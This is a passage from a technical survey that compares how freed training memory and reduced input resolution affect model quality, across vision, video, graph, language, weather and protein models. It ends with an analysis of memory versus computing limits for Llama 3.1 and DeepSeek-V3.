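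Wang and colleagues did not hold computing constant across patch sizes, so the networks with small patches did far more arithmetic, and the gains combine the effects of finer detail and more computing. They did check whether using the same computing for a larger network would have worked better. Adding weights to Adventurer stopped helping at about 760 million, while shrinking its patches kept helping. For an ordinary vision transformer with a moderate amount of computing, the two approaches worked about equally well.

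### Small people in large photographs

Most ImageNet photographs show a fairly large object that is still recognisable when the photograph is shrunk. Counting people in a crowd is a harder test of reduced resolution. Bakhtiarnia and colleagues took a network that was trained on photographs of 1024 × 768 pixels and miscounted by 6.3 people on average, and retrained it on shrunken copies. They also cut the full-size photographs into crops and added up the counts, without retraining the network.

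| Pixels processed at once | Average error, shrunken photograph | Average error, crops |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 768 (whole photograph) | 6.31 | 6.31 |
| 512 × 384 | 9.01 | 6.40 |
| 256 × 192 | 16.06 | 6.67 |

Shrinking images to a quarter of their pixels raised the counting error by 43 percent. On ImageNet, the same reduction, from 448 × 448 to 224 × 224 with the same patch size, raised the classification error by about 11 percent. Cropping raised the counting error by only 1 percent, so counting depends much more on fine detail than on the wider scene. Cropping also solves the memory problem, but the network must run once for every crop.

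### When a shrunken picture gives the same gradient

Ji found that shrinking 1024-pixel pictures substantially changes an image generator's training gradients even at noise levels well above 0.2, where 1 is pure noise. The standard argument implies that training on the smaller pictures should be harmless above about 0.2, because the noise hides the detail they lose.

The gap measures the angle between the gradients from the shrunken picture and the full-size one. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Ji subtracted the gap caused by just decoding and re-encoding the full-size picture.

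| Shrinking from 1024 pixels to | Tokens left, of about 4,100 | Gap at pure noise | Noise levels at which the gap stayed small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 896 | 3,000 | 0.02 | 0.5 to 0.94 |
| 768 | 2,160 | 0.06 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 0.30 | None |

"Small" means below 0.09, or an angle of about 24 degrees, which is a generous limit. The gap for 512-pixel pictures is 0.30, or about 46 degrees, and it exists even when noise completely hides the picture.

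Ji attributes this to two effects. The first comes from losing picture detail. It depends on how much the picture shrinks, and it fades as noise increases. The second is a gap that remains at every noise level because the network has fewer tokens to work with. This gap was the same when going from 1024 to 768 pixels as from 896 to 768, which both leave the same number of tokens. It was only about half as large when going from 1024 to 896, even though that shrinks the picture by nearly the same proportion as going from 896 to 768.

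Part of the second effect comes from how the network encodes each token's position. When Ji spaced the positions in the small picture as they would be in the full-size one, the gap at 768 pixels disappeared, but the gap at 512 shrank by only about 30 percent.

Ji then trained small add-ons on two sets of pictures, one of 60 and one of 15, using 896-pixel copies only at noise levels above 0.5. The finished weights differed from those of a full-size run no more than the weights from a repeat of that run did, and the repeat differed only because GPU arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. Using the small copies at every noise level gave a worse match. The results show that selective shrinking can be harmless, but the runs were very short and used only one image generator, so the finding may not hold more widely.

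### How much of a video reaches the network

A full-HD frame has 1920 × 1080 pixels and takes 6.2 MB at one byte for each of three colours. At 60 frames per second, raw video takes 373 MB per second, or 1.3 TB per hour. One convolutional layer with 32 channels would produce 8 GB of activations for each second of video at 2 bytes per number. A vision transformer with 16 × 16 patches would turn an hour of this video into 1.75 billion tokens.

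Builders reduce this amount in several ways, often all at once:

- They skip frames. Sixteen frames from an hour of video is one every 3 minutes and 45 seconds.
- They shrink the frames. At 160 × 160 pixels, a common size for training video encoders, a frame has one eighty-first of the pixels in full HD.
- They put more pixels into each token. Some video generators use one token for every 32 × 32 pixels.

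The long-video models that Dong and colleagues tested received 5,760 tokens per video. Dividing every frame of an hour of full-HD video into 16 × 16 patches would produce 300,000 times as many.

#### Many small frames or a few sharp ones

Dong and colleagues divided those 5,760 tokens in different ways. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, gave on three sets of questions about videos.

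| Frames | Width and height | VideoMME | MLVU | LVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Full | 57.8 | 58.9 | 38.6 |
| 64 | Half | 62.3 | 65.4 | 40.9 |
| 256 | Quarter | 64.4 | 69.4 | 43.7 |

Scores were higher with more frames on all three sets, and a larger version of the model produced the same ranking. But VideoLLaMA3, a different model, scored much higher on VideoMME with 64 half-size frames (64.4 percent) than with 256 quarter-size ones (50.0 percent). The best balance between frame count and resolution therefore depends on the model as well as the question.

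About a quarter of VideoMME's questions are about text in the video or the attributes of objects. On these, 64 half-size frames scored 72.7 percent and 256 quarter-size frames scored 71.9. The difference is small even though the researchers picked these two categories because shrinking the frames lowered their scores the most. On the other questions, the quarter-size frames scored 3.2 points higher. A mixture of 128 small frames and 8 full-size ones did better on both groups, scoring 77.1 percent on the first and 63.1 percent on the second.

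Shrinking frames before encoding also gave better results than discarding tokens afterward. Some methods run all 256 full-size frames through the image encoder and then drop about 94 percent of the resulting tokens. With the same 5,760 tokens left, these methods scored 57.0 and 59.3 percent on VideoMME, compared with 64.4 percent for frames shrunk beforehand. They also added 15.4 GB to a base memory use of 8.3 GB, while the small frames added 1.3 GB.

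#### What a token budget means for training

Dong and colleagues tested models that were already trained, so their limit of 5,760 tokens applied only to inference. A model trained only on quarter-size frames might never learn to read small text, even if its later input included a few sharp frames.

Training a model with 36 layers and a width of 2,560, about the size of Qwen3-VL-4B, would require storing 18 GB of activations for 5,760 tokens, according to the formula from Korthikanti and colleagues. Using all 256 frames at full size would produce 92,160 tokens and require 289 GB of activations, about the memory capacity of a Rubin GPU.

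Checkpointing would make the larger input's memory use manageable. Keeping only the activations that enter each layer would take 17 GB, and recomputing one layer at a time would take another 8 GB, for a total of about 25 GB plus some memory for the image encoder. But attention would have to make 256 times as many comparisons as with 5,760 tokens on every training step, so shrinking frames is largely a way to save time.

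### Recomputing over time

Some tasks, such as finding the exact moment an action starts, depend on individual frames. For long videos, as for pathology slides, builders have usually trained a small network on the saved output of a frozen encoder, so the encoder never adapts to the task.

Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *TimeLoc*, trained the encoder as well. They computed the exact gradient with the same kind of recomputation as the streaming method for pathology slides, applied to chunks of video instead of tiles. The chunks do not need to overlap as tiles do, because the encoder processes each 16-frame clip independently.

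The method can handle videos of more than 36,000 frames, or ten minutes at 60 frames per second. An encoder with a width of 1,024 and 24 layers, the size used with this method, would store about 0.67 GB of activations for each 800-token clip, or 1.5 TB for a video of 2,250 clips. The final output for all 36,000 frames takes less than 0.1 GB. Recomputation stores only one chunk's activations at a time, but adds an extra forward pass through the encoder.

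On THUMOS14, a standard set of videos for locating actions, TimeLoc scored 75.0 out of 100. The best earlier method that trained through the encoder updated only small added layers, and it scored 73.7 with the same encoder and 74.4 with one twice as large. On TACoS, a set of cooking videos up to 40 minutes long, TimeLoc found the right moment 11.5 percentage points more often than an earlier method. Much of this gain may have come from other changes, since Zhang and colleagues also retrained the network that reads the text queries. They shrank frames to 160 × 160 pixels for both datasets, so with recomputation they kept the video's length but not its detail.

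*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (Keiblinger, 2025) directly measures the value of longer training sequences, which *TimeLoc* does not, but it uses recorded views of a computer terminal instead of camera footage. The model processes one frame at a time, updates a running summary and predicts the next keystroke. Recomputing activations keeps memory roughly constant regardless of the number of frames, but training time grows in proportion to it.

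With the number of weights fixed, the loss fell steadily as training sequences got longer. At equal training time, runs with longer sequences were behind at first, then overtook the runs with shorter sequences and stayed ahead. The loss also improved at early positions in a sequence, which suggests that the model learned to follow events better and was not just using the extra frames to make its later predictions. Terminal frames are much simpler than video, so this is encouraging but limited evidence for training on long videos.

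### Keeping only part of each frame sharp

The human eye sees fine detail only near the centre of its gaze and builds up a scene by moving. Mall, Jain and Henriques (2026), in *HiResNets*, built the same idea into the layers of a network. Each group of layers works as follows:

1. A small set of layers chooses a focus point from the current activations.
2. The software resamples the activations into rings around that point, with the rings getting wider further out.
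3. The convolutional layers process the resampled version.
4. The software converts the result back to an ordinary grid and adds it to a high-resolution copy that runs through the whole network.

If each ring reaches twice as far as the previous one, ten rings reach 1,024 pixels from the focus point and eleven reach 2,048. Doubling the frame's width and height therefore adds one ring, while an ordinary grid would need four times as many points. Different groups of layers can focus on different places, so the high-resolution copy gradually gathers detail from several parts of the frame.

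The table compares a HiResNet with YOLOv11, a popular object detector, on two sets of footage from head-mounted cameras. Each cell gives two scores, the first with frames up to 640 pixels and the second with frames up to 1,200.

| Objects | YOLOv11 | HiResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Small, EgoObjects | 33 → 36 | 39 → 45 |
| Large, EgoObjects | 32 → 35 | 33 → 36 |
| Small, Ego4D | 40 → 43 | 46 → 51 |
| Large, Ego4D | 25 → 28 | 26 → 29 |

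Higher resolution improved the HiResNet's score by 5 to 6 points on small objects and 3 points on large ones. Its lead over YOLOv11 on small objects was already 6 points at the lower resolution, so most of the lead comes from its design rather than the extra pixels. On a test of detecting parts of objects, such as a button on a phone, increasing the resolution from 640 to 1,400 pixels raised the HiResNet's score from 47 to 53. The larger frames had almost five times as many pixels but took only 1.5 times as long to process.

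The design reduces computation more than memory use. The high-resolution copy still grows with the number of pixels, and the whole network uses up to 10 GB at 4K. Mall and colleagues describe a way to remove the copy, but the computation it requires would grow with the square of the network's depth, and they have not built it.

### Training video generators on compressed video

Developers usually compress video before training a generator on it. A separate network, trained beforehand, turns the frames into a much smaller grid of numbers and can convert that grid back into pixels. The generator works only on the grid, so its activations never reach the size of the original video.

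*PixelWizard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to generate video at up to 4K. One model first sets the motion and layout in frames of 448 × 256 pixels. Compression reduces the width and height by a factor of 16, and each token then covers 2 × 2 positions, so a frame becomes 14 × 8 = 112 tokens. A 4K frame of 3840 × 2160 would need about 8,100 tokens with the same compression. A second model then adds fine texture at high resolution, using the first model's output as a guide.

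The original model distorted objects when run on small frames, and the first stage worked only after Li and colleagues trained the model further on 65,000 low-resolution samples. Ji's measurements also point to the lack of such training as the cause, since a network adapts to the number of tokens it trains on. A builder cannot assume that a model trained at one size will work at another.

To train the second model, the team made guides by blurring and shrinking real video and adding noise, so the model learned to invent plausible texture. Film-makers want this, but invented detail would be dangerous in a medical scan or in footage needed as evidence.

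Li and colleagues give several reasons why generating 4K video is hard, and memory is only one of them. Each token in a large frame covers less of the scene, so training tends to concentrate on local texture and neglect overall structure. The computation needed rises steeply with the number of tokens, and good 4K footage is scarce and expensive. They mention memory mainly in connection with distillation, which makes generators faster but requires keeping a teacher model and a student model in memory together. Their method uses no teacher, generates 4K video on one H200 GPU, and is more than 10 times as fast as running the original model directly at high resolution.

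### When the lost detail matters, and why builders discard it

The size of the important object after shrinking is a better guide to what is lost than the size of the original picture. In video, the timing of an event also matters, because a sharp frame every four minutes will miss most short events. Small frames every 14 seconds will catch more of them but may make a sign unreadable.

| Task | What shrinking or skipping frames loses | Main reason builders do it |
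|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | Little: about 11% more errors with a quarter of the pixels | Computing time |
| Counting people in crowds | A lot: 43% more error with a quarter of the pixels | Memory, which crops avoid at almost no loss |
| Detecting small objects | Several points of accuracy | Computing time, and memory at the highest resolutions |
| Answering questions about long videos | Mostly events between frames, and sometimes text | Computing time, since attention slows sharply as tokens increase |
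| Locating events in long videos | The chance to adapt the encoder, if builders freeze it | Memory, until recomputation over time |
| Generating 4K video | Real texture, which the model replaces with invented texture | Computing time and a shortage of 4K footage |

Memory was an obstacle in crowd counting and in locating events in video, but crops and recomputation largely removed it, though both add running time. Memory-efficient training is therefore most useful where a network has to adapt to a whole long video and the builder has time for the extra passes. For ordinary photographs, doubling a GPU's memory without making it faster would improve accuracy very little.

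## Whether freed memory has produced larger and better models

Builders have had general recipes for saving training memory since 2016, so published models should show how they used the freed memory. A paper can show that a larger model fits in memory, that its builders trained it, or that it beat a smaller model given the same computing time. Only the third result helps a builder with a fixed computing budget, because a smaller model that ran for less time might have caught up if it had run for as long.

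### Three older cases, 2018 to 2021

Google's GPipe software (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) was an early way to train models too large for one chip's memory. It gave each chip a run of consecutive layers and cut the batch into small groups, so that the second chip could work on one group while the first started the next. Each chip kept only the activations at the boundaries between chips and recomputed the others in the backward pass. With K chips and M groups, the chips would sit idle for (K − 1)/(M + K − 1) of each step, or 16 percent for 4 chips and 16 groups. Huang and colleagues found the actual idle time negligible at that ratio of groups to chips, partly because chips could recompute activations while they waited.

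These changes raised the largest image classifier that fit on one 8 GB chip from 82 million weights to 318 million, and eight chips could hold one with 1.8 billion. The largest transformer that fit grew from 282 million weights on one 16 GB chip to 83.9 billion on 128 chips. These are only the sizes that fit in memory, and the largest model the team reports training had 6 billion weights.

The classifier they trained had 557 million weights and took 480 × 480 pixel images as input. It scored 84.4 percent on ImageNet, compared with 83.9 percent for the best earlier network trained on the same images. Another team had already reached 85.4 percent by training first on a private set of Instagram images, so extra data seems to have helped more than extra size.

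The 6-billion-weight model translated between English and 102 other languages. It beat separate 350-million-weight models on 100 language pairs, but each of those was trained on text from only one pair, so the gain combines the effects of size and pooled data. Better evidence comes from four models trained on the same text, with 400 million, 1.3 billion, 3 billion and 6 billion weights. Quality rose with size, though by less after 1.3 billion. The larger models also did more arithmetic per sentence, and the smaller ones got no extra training to make up for this.

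Larger batches also improved results. When Huang and colleagues raised the batch for a standard model from 260,000 tokens to 4 million, its German–English score on BLEU, a translation measure out of 100, rose from 30.92 to 32.71. Part of this gain may come from extra computing, because a larger batch means more text for each update.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer V2*, scaled a vision transformer that computes attention inside small windows of the image to 3 billion weights. At that size, the weights and optimizer state alone would have taken 48 GB on every GPU, and their A100s had 40 GB. They sharded the optimizer state and used activation checkpointing, which made training up to 30 percent slower. Images of 1536 × 1536 pixels still did not fit, so the early layers also computed attention piece by piece.

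The finished model set records in object detection (63.1, against 61.3 for the previous best), in labelling every pixel in an image (59.9 against 58.4) and in recognising actions in video (86.8 against 85.4). On the standard ImageNet test it came slightly behind, at 90.17 percent against 90.88. Liu and colleagues say they did not match the models on computing or training data in these comparisons.

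A version with 197 million weights, trained for detection on pictures of the same size, scored 60.8. The 3-billion-weight model scored 2.3 points higher, but it had also trained on 70 million labelled photographs instead of 14 million and had an extra round of detection training. The team estimates that the larger model's first phase of training took up to 25 times as long.

Memory was not the only obstacle. An earlier design with 658 million weights could not finish training because activations grew out of control in the deeper layers, and the team had to change how the network rescales them. Although their methods could handle images 1536 pixels on a side, they saved computation in the first phase by using images 192 pixels on a side, which have one sixty-fourth as many pixels.

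The clearest example of using freed memory to add layers comes from networks that work on graphs, which are sets of linked items. Li, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Training Graph Neural Networks with 1000 Layers*, predicted what proteins do from a graph of how they are related. An ordinary network took 27.1 GB at 112 layers and ran out of memory beyond that, while a reversible one with 1,001 layers trained in 2.86 GB.

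The table gives scores on a scale where guessing gets 50 and a perfect network gets 100.

| Network | Weights | Training memory | Score | Score with extra averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 112 layers | 2.4 million | 27.1 GB | 85.94 | – |
| Reversible, 1,001 layers | 20 million | 2.86 GB | 87.06 | 87.74 |
| Reversible, 448 wider layers | 68 million | 7.91 GB | 87.41 | 88.24 |

The previous record was 86.91. The scores in the last column come from averaging ten predictions made on larger pieces of the graph, and the wider network also had a different training setting for those scores. Without the averaging, the 1,001-layer network beat the record by only 0.15 points, which is about the spread between repeat runs.

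The deeper network still beat the 112-layer network by more than a point, but with nine times as many layers it needed roughly nine times the arithmetic, plus up to 40 percent for reversing the layers. It took 13.5 days to train on one V100 GPU. The 112-layer network would have taken 1 to 1.5 days, so about ten of them could have been trained in the same time. Li and colleagues did not test whether ten averaged together would have done as well.

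Reversibility was probably not essential either. By the square-root rule, checkpointing a 1,001-layer network requires storing about 63 layers' activations, or around 19 GB at this width, which is less than the ordinary 112-layer network used.

### Reversible language models against ordinary ones

Gal and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch in three versions: an ordinary one, one with the midpoint update, and one with the leapfrog update. The table gives their loss on unseen text (lower is better).

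| Weights | Ordinary | Midpoint | Leapfrog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.902 | 2.915 | 2.943 |
| 772 million | 2.699 | 2.618 | 2.609 |

The reversible versions were slightly worse at the small size and better at the large one, where their perplexity was 8 to 9 percent lower. The paper reports one figure for each model and no spread across repeat runs, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

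They also gave the models five multiple-choice tests, and the reversible versions did better on some and worse on others. These results carry little information because all the models scored close to chance. The ordinary 772-million-weight model scored 53.2 and 50.3 percent on the two tests with two options per question, and between 22 and 24 percent on the three with four.

All the versions used the same settings, but the reversible ones took 30 to 50 percent more computing time per step for the same batch. An ordinary model could have used that extra time for about a third more steps. The ordinary version also fitted in memory at both sizes. The experiment therefore shows that a reversible design need not make a language model worse, but not that freed memory led to a better one.

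Converting an existing model slightly reduced its quality. TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, lost between 0.5 and 2.6 points on four of the five tests after conversion and gained 1.3 on the fifth. SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion weights, fell from 50.4 to 49.0 percent on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects.

Small image classifiers show a similar pattern. Hascoet and colleagues compared networks with 3 to 4 million weights. An ordinary network reached 94.7 percent accuracy using 1.01 GB of memory, and the block-reversible version reached 94.5 percent using 348 MB. The hybrid, which also reverses individual operations, used only 200 MB, but its accuracy fell to 93.3 percent.

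### A 120-billion-weight model on eight GPUs

The most ambitious recent use of reversibility is LightningLM, a family of mixture-of-experts models described in *Reversible Foundations*. The largest has 118.67 billion weights and uses 5.93 billion of them for each token. The School of AI in Bengaluru had trained it by June 2026 on a single machine with eight GPUs.

To initialize the model, the builders trained a smaller one with 1.78 billion weights, turned it into a mixture of experts with 5 billion, deepened that to 9 billion, and then made 23 copies of each of its 20 experts, for 460 in total. They reset a random half of each copy's inner units so that the copies could diverge. Without further measures, the part of the network that chooses experts tends to settle on one copy of each original expert and ignore the others, which reduces the useful capacity towards that of the original 20.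 The count of stored weights therefore overstates how much larger the model is.

The model fit in memory partly because reversibility removed most of the stored activations. The experts' weights also stayed frozen in 8-bit form, and training updated only adapters with 2.26 billion weights. At 12 bytes per weight, the adapters need 27 GB of training state, while training the more than 100 billion expert weights directly would need over 1.2 TB.

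Checkpointing might also have worked here in place of reversibility. Each GPU handled about 65,500 tokens per step at a width of 4,096. An ordinary transformer layer would store 9 GB for those tokens by the formula from Korthikanti and colleagues, or 183 GB over 20 layers. Checkpointing, which keeps only each layer's input and recomputes one layer at a time, would take about 20 GB. The estimate is rough because LightningLM is not an ordinary transformer, but the difference is large.

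The builders finished training and released the model with a training loss of 1.78. *Reversible Foundations* reports no benchmark scores. It includes no matched run without reversibility, on the grounds that such a run would not fit in memory, and no matched run in which the 9-billion-weight model keeps training for the same number of hours. It measures success by whether the loss on unseen text kept falling, which shows that the model learned but not that its size justified the resources used.

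By contrast, the builders released the smallest model in a version trained without reversibility, because on GPUs with 80 GB that version fitted a batch of 32 and ran faster than the reversible one. Reversibility did allow larger batches on GPUs with 40 GB, where the ordinary version could not go above a batch of 8, while the reversible version ran a batch of 32 with at least 25 GB to spare on each GPU.

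### Weather models and protein structures

A global weather model takes the whole atmosphere as its input. ERA5, the standard record of past weather, has roughly a million grid points, spaced about 30 km apart. With one token per point, a transformer layer 1,000 numbers wide would store about 35 GB of activations. Most developers reduce this by grouping several points into each token.

The weather model ORBIT reached 113 billion weights by sharding the training state, but this did little to reduce the memory used by activations. A later weather model, *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025), keeps one token per grid point. It computes attention within windows of 60 × 60 points and spreads the windows across machines, so sixteen machines each hold one sixteenth of the activations. This also reduces the need for checkpointing, which adds a third more computation.

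The AERIS team ran models of 1.3 to 80 billion weights on the Aurora supercomputer, using up to 120,960 GPU units at once. They report forecasts better than the leading conventional system, the European ensemble forecast, and competitive with GenCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. The AERIS forecasts also stayed stable for 90 days, while GenCast becomes unstable after two weeks at this resolution. The systems differ in many ways, so these comparisons cannot isolate what the finer tokens or the extra weights contributed.

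*ORBIT-2* (Wang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem called downscaling, which means adding detail to a coarse climate simulation. Transformers for images had been limited to about 188,000 tokens, and one earlier model reached 12 km resolution over Europe but only 50 to 60 km over the globe. ORBIT-2 handled 4.2 billion tokens with a model of 9.5 million weights, or 671 million tokens with 10 billion weights.

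ORBIT-2's gain came largely from reducing computation. It runs its transformer on the coarse input instead of an enlarged copy, and uses larger patches where little is happening. It also cuts the map into overlapping tiles that separate GPUs process on their own, which assumes that distant weather barely affects the detail at a given point. On 7 km maps of the United States, the reported R² (the share of variation that the model explains) is 0.98 for rainfall and 0.99 for temperature. The 4.2 billion tokens and the global 0.9 km maps are evidence of what the system can process, not of its accuracy.

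Weather models also run short of memory when they are trained on long forecasts. A model that forecasts six hours ahead reaches five days by running 20 times, with each forecast as the input to the next. Training it on the five-day result requires backpropagating through all 20 steps. *TERRA* (2026) explains that every step reuses the same weights but adds its own activations, so activations come to dominate memory use even in a model with many weights.

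Protein-structure models built like AlphaFold 3 keep a record for every pair of tokens and compare each pair with a third token, so memory and computation both grow with the cube of the length (La, 2025, *MegaFold*). With four attention heads and 2 bytes per number, one such operation produces 1 GB of scores for 500 tokens, 8 GB for 1,000 and 64 GB for 2,000. Builders therefore train on crops of the protein, but cropping can separate parts of the chain that fold against each other.

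La's system uses a kernel that needs less memory and splits the pair records across GPUs. This would allow longer crops, but doubling the crop length would still take eight times as much computation.

### What happens when only the input grows

Weather researchers often cite earlier work for the claim that finer inputs improve forecasts, as AERIS and *TERRA* do to justify their designs. Studies that vary the input directly are more informative. In a side experiment, the Swin team trained classifiers on 256-pixel photographs, then trained them for 30 more passes on larger ones.

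| Picture width | Tiny network | Small network | Base network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 81.8% | 83.7% | 84.2% |
| 384 | 83.2% | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| 512 | 83.8% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| 768 | 84.2% | – | – |

The Base network is as deep as the Small one, but its layers are a third wider. The wider layers take about 1.8 times the arithmetic and added 0.5 points at 256 pixels. Doubling the picture's width and height takes at least four times the arithmetic and added 1.7 points to the Small network. Higher resolution therefore gave a somewhat better return than wider layers, although part of the gain came from the extra passes, and the attention windows grew along with the pictures.

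Larger inputs do not always help. Li and colleagues could fit a whole graph of products in memory with their reversible network, but it scored 78.77 percent when trained on the whole graph and 82.16 percent when trained on random pieces, which also took less than half the memory. Random crops of scans and random samples of pathology tiles work in much the same way.

Most recent studies of input size let computing time rise with the input, including the 2025 patch-size study on photographs, the 2026 work on CT scans of walnuts, and the nnU-Net tests with larger memory budgets. Keiblinger's model of a computer terminal comes closest to an equal-time test, and it performed better with longer sequences at equal training time. This is also the best evidence so far that freed memory can improve a model of fixed size, but it covers only one simple kind of input.

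In the table of cases, "fitted" means the team ran training steps or measured the memory. The last column shows whether a smaller model or input had the same computing time.

| Work | Largest that fitted | Evidence of better results | Equal computing time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPipe | 83.9 billion weights | Quality rose up to 6 billion weights, with shrinking gains | No |
| Swin Transformer V2 | 3 billion weights | 2.3 points in detection, with more data | No, up to 25 times as long in the first phase |
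| 1,001-layer graph network | 1,001 layers | 1.1 points over 112 layers | No, at least 9 times the arithmetic |
| Reversible GPT-2 | No larger model tried | Lower loss at 772 million weights only | No, the reversible models had more |
| LightningLM | 118.67 billion stored weights | None beyond falling loss | No comparison |
| AERIS | 80 billion weights | Better than the European ensemble forecast | No |
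| ORBIT-2 | 4.2 billion tokens | High accuracy at 7 km | No |
| Keiblinger's terminal model | Longer sequences, same weights | Lower loss | Yes |

### The objection that extra depth soon stops helping

Checkpointing and reversibility make training memory depend less on the number of layers, which helps little if builders have no use for more layers. *Reversible Foundations* cites a 2026 analysis by Fahim and Karim, who argue that every network has a critical depth, which grows more slowly than the network's width, and that each layer added past that depth raises the loss.

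LightningLM's builders followed this advice. They estimated that a dense layer of width 4,096 has about 200 million weights, and divided the number of weights a token passes through by that figure. This gave 8 layers for the smallest model and about 22 for the largest, and they settled on 20. They added no layers when they went from 9 billion stored weights to 118.67 billion, even though the design was reversible, so extra layers would have taken almost no activation memory.

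Other results favor deeper models. Huang and colleagues compared two translation models of 1.3 billion weights, one with 24 layers in each half and a wider one with 12. The two did equally well on languages with plenty of text, but the deeper model did much better on languages with little. Meta's recommendation model also improved each time its builders added layers.

Results on the protein graph are mixed. Going from 112 layers to 1,001 helped, but so did using memory for wider layers, since the network with 448 wide layers beat the one with 1,001 narrow layers. Li and colleagues also built networks whose layers all share one set of weights, so extra depth adds computation but no weights. In these networks, the gains from depth shrank after about seven layers, so much of the benefit of the deeper networks may have come from having more weights.

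Very deep networks can also be hard to train for reasons unrelated to memory. After a few thousand steps, Huang and colleagues' translation models became far too confident in their predictions, and a noisy example could then ruin the training run. They had to initialize the weights at smaller values and cap the network's outputs. Liu and colleagues saw a similar instability in their vision model.

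The objection is weaker than it looks, though, because memory saved by storing fewer layers' activations can be used for something other than more layers. If checkpointing cuts a 100-layer network's activation memory to a fifth, the builder can keep the 100 layers and process five times as many tokens at once. LightningLM used the memory it saved for longer sequences and larger batches, and the 448-layer graph network used it for wider layers.

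Checkpointing helps less with scans. A crop with five times as many voxels is only 1.7 times as long on each side, and checkpointing frees less memory in the shallow networks often used for scans.

### The experiment that is missing

A fair test would give every network the same GPU-hours, data and effort in tuning. It needs four runs:

1. The best small design, with ordinary training. If it stops improving early, the spare time should go to training several copies and averaging their predictions.
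2. The same small design with a memory-saving method and a larger batch.
3. A larger design, or a larger input, that fits only with the memory-saving method.
4. The larger design with ordinary training, on a GPU with enough memory to hold it.

If the larger design trained with memory saving beats the small design, the freed memory was worth using. If the larger design beats the small one only when trained without memory saving, recomputation took too much of the training time. If using a larger batch does as well as using the larger design, the builder did not need a different network. If the small design wins every comparison, memory was not the main limit at that budget.

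The result could depend on how long the runs last, since small networks and small inputs usually learn faster at first. The test therefore needs at least three training times, such as a tenth of the planned time, the full planned time, and three times the planned time.

Starting with the protein graph would take little compute. Ordinary training of a network with 448 narrow layers would need roughly 135 GB, which fits on a B200 with 180 GB. All four runs could use that GPU, with a software cap of 32 GB on the first three, so that they differ in available memory but not in GPU speed. Judging by the 13.5 days for 1,001 layers, a reversible run of 448 layers would take about six days on the older V100 and less on a B200, so the four runs at full length would take under 24 GPU-days.

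## Which builders are stopped by memory and which by computing time

A training job needs enough GPUs to hold it in memory and enough to finish it before the builder's deadline. If holding the job takes more GPUs than finishing it on time, memory is the limit. If finishing on time takes more, computing time is the limit, and saving memory changes little. The two numbers can differ by a factor of hundreds, so they are worth working out for particular builders.

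### A large laboratory

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token), on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights on 2,048 H800 GPUs (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between GPUs to comply with export rules. It also has 80 GB of memory (*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, 2025).

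The table uses 12 bytes of training state per weight. Llama's training time comes from Meta's computing budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and a measured speed of 400 trillion operations per second per GPU. DeepSeek's comes from the 2.664 million GPU-hours it reports for the main training run.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Weights used for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
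| Training state | 4.9 TB | 8.1 TB |
| HBM in the whole cluster | 1,311 TB | 164 TB |
| HBM divided by training state | 270 | 20 |
| GPUs needed to hold the training state | 61 | 101 |
| Training time on the whole cluster | 67 days | 54 days |
| Training time on only the GPUs that hold the state | 49 years | 3 years |

Both labs needed far more GPUs to finish training than to hold the training state in memory. Counting 16 bytes per weight instead of 12 lowers the ratios to about 200 to 1 and 15 to 1, which doesn't change the conclusion.

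DeepSeek's surplus is much smaller because its model is sparse. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that computation grows with the number of weights each token uses, while memory has to hold all the model's weights, along with their gradients and running averages. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many weights as it uses per token. A dense model with 37 billion weights would have needed about the same arithmetic, and the cluster would have had 370 times the HBM needed to hold its training state. Adding experts uses up this surplus but adds little computing time.

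The surplus can disappear in post-training, the shorter training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours for it. The 101 GPUs needed to hold the training state could do that work in about two days, so a lab that only wanted to repeat this stage would need most of those GPUs for their memory. Later reasoning models have had much longer post-training, which makes computing time matter more again.

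#### Memory per chip still shapes how labs split the work

Each GPU has to fit its share of the job in its own memory, however much the cluster has in total. Meta spread each copy of Llama over 128 GPUs, splitting every layer across the eight GPUs of a server and dividing the layers among 16 servers. The training state of one copy comes to 38 GB per GPU, nearly half the available memory. Meta reduced this by also splitting the gradients and running averages among the 128 copies. By doing this and carefully freeing data it no longer needed, Meta could train on sequences of 8,000 tokens without activation checkpointing.

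Longer sequences used up that spare memory. By the formula from Korthikanti and colleagues, training on a single sequence of 131,072 tokens would require storing about 9 TB of activations, nearly twice the size of the model's training state. Spread across 128 GPUs, that is 72 GB each. Meta split these sequences 16 ways, using 2,048 GPUs for each copy of the model. The GPUs ran at 38 percent of their peak speed, compared with 41 percent for the shorter sequences.

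DeepSeek divided its layers into 16 groups and spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight machines. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), it avoided splitting individual weight matrices because that requires fast links, and the H800's links run at 400 GB per second instead of the H100's 900. To save GPU memory without such splitting, it recomputed a few operations that take little compute and moved an extra averaged copy of the weights to host memory.

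Spreading experts over many GPUs also means sending tokens between them. According to the Nvidia report, this traffic can take up to 60 percent of training time if the software handles it badly. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by computing while data was moving. GPUs with more memory could each hold more experts and exchange less data, so more memory would still help large labs, mainly by making training faster.

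### How the computing budget sets the size of a model

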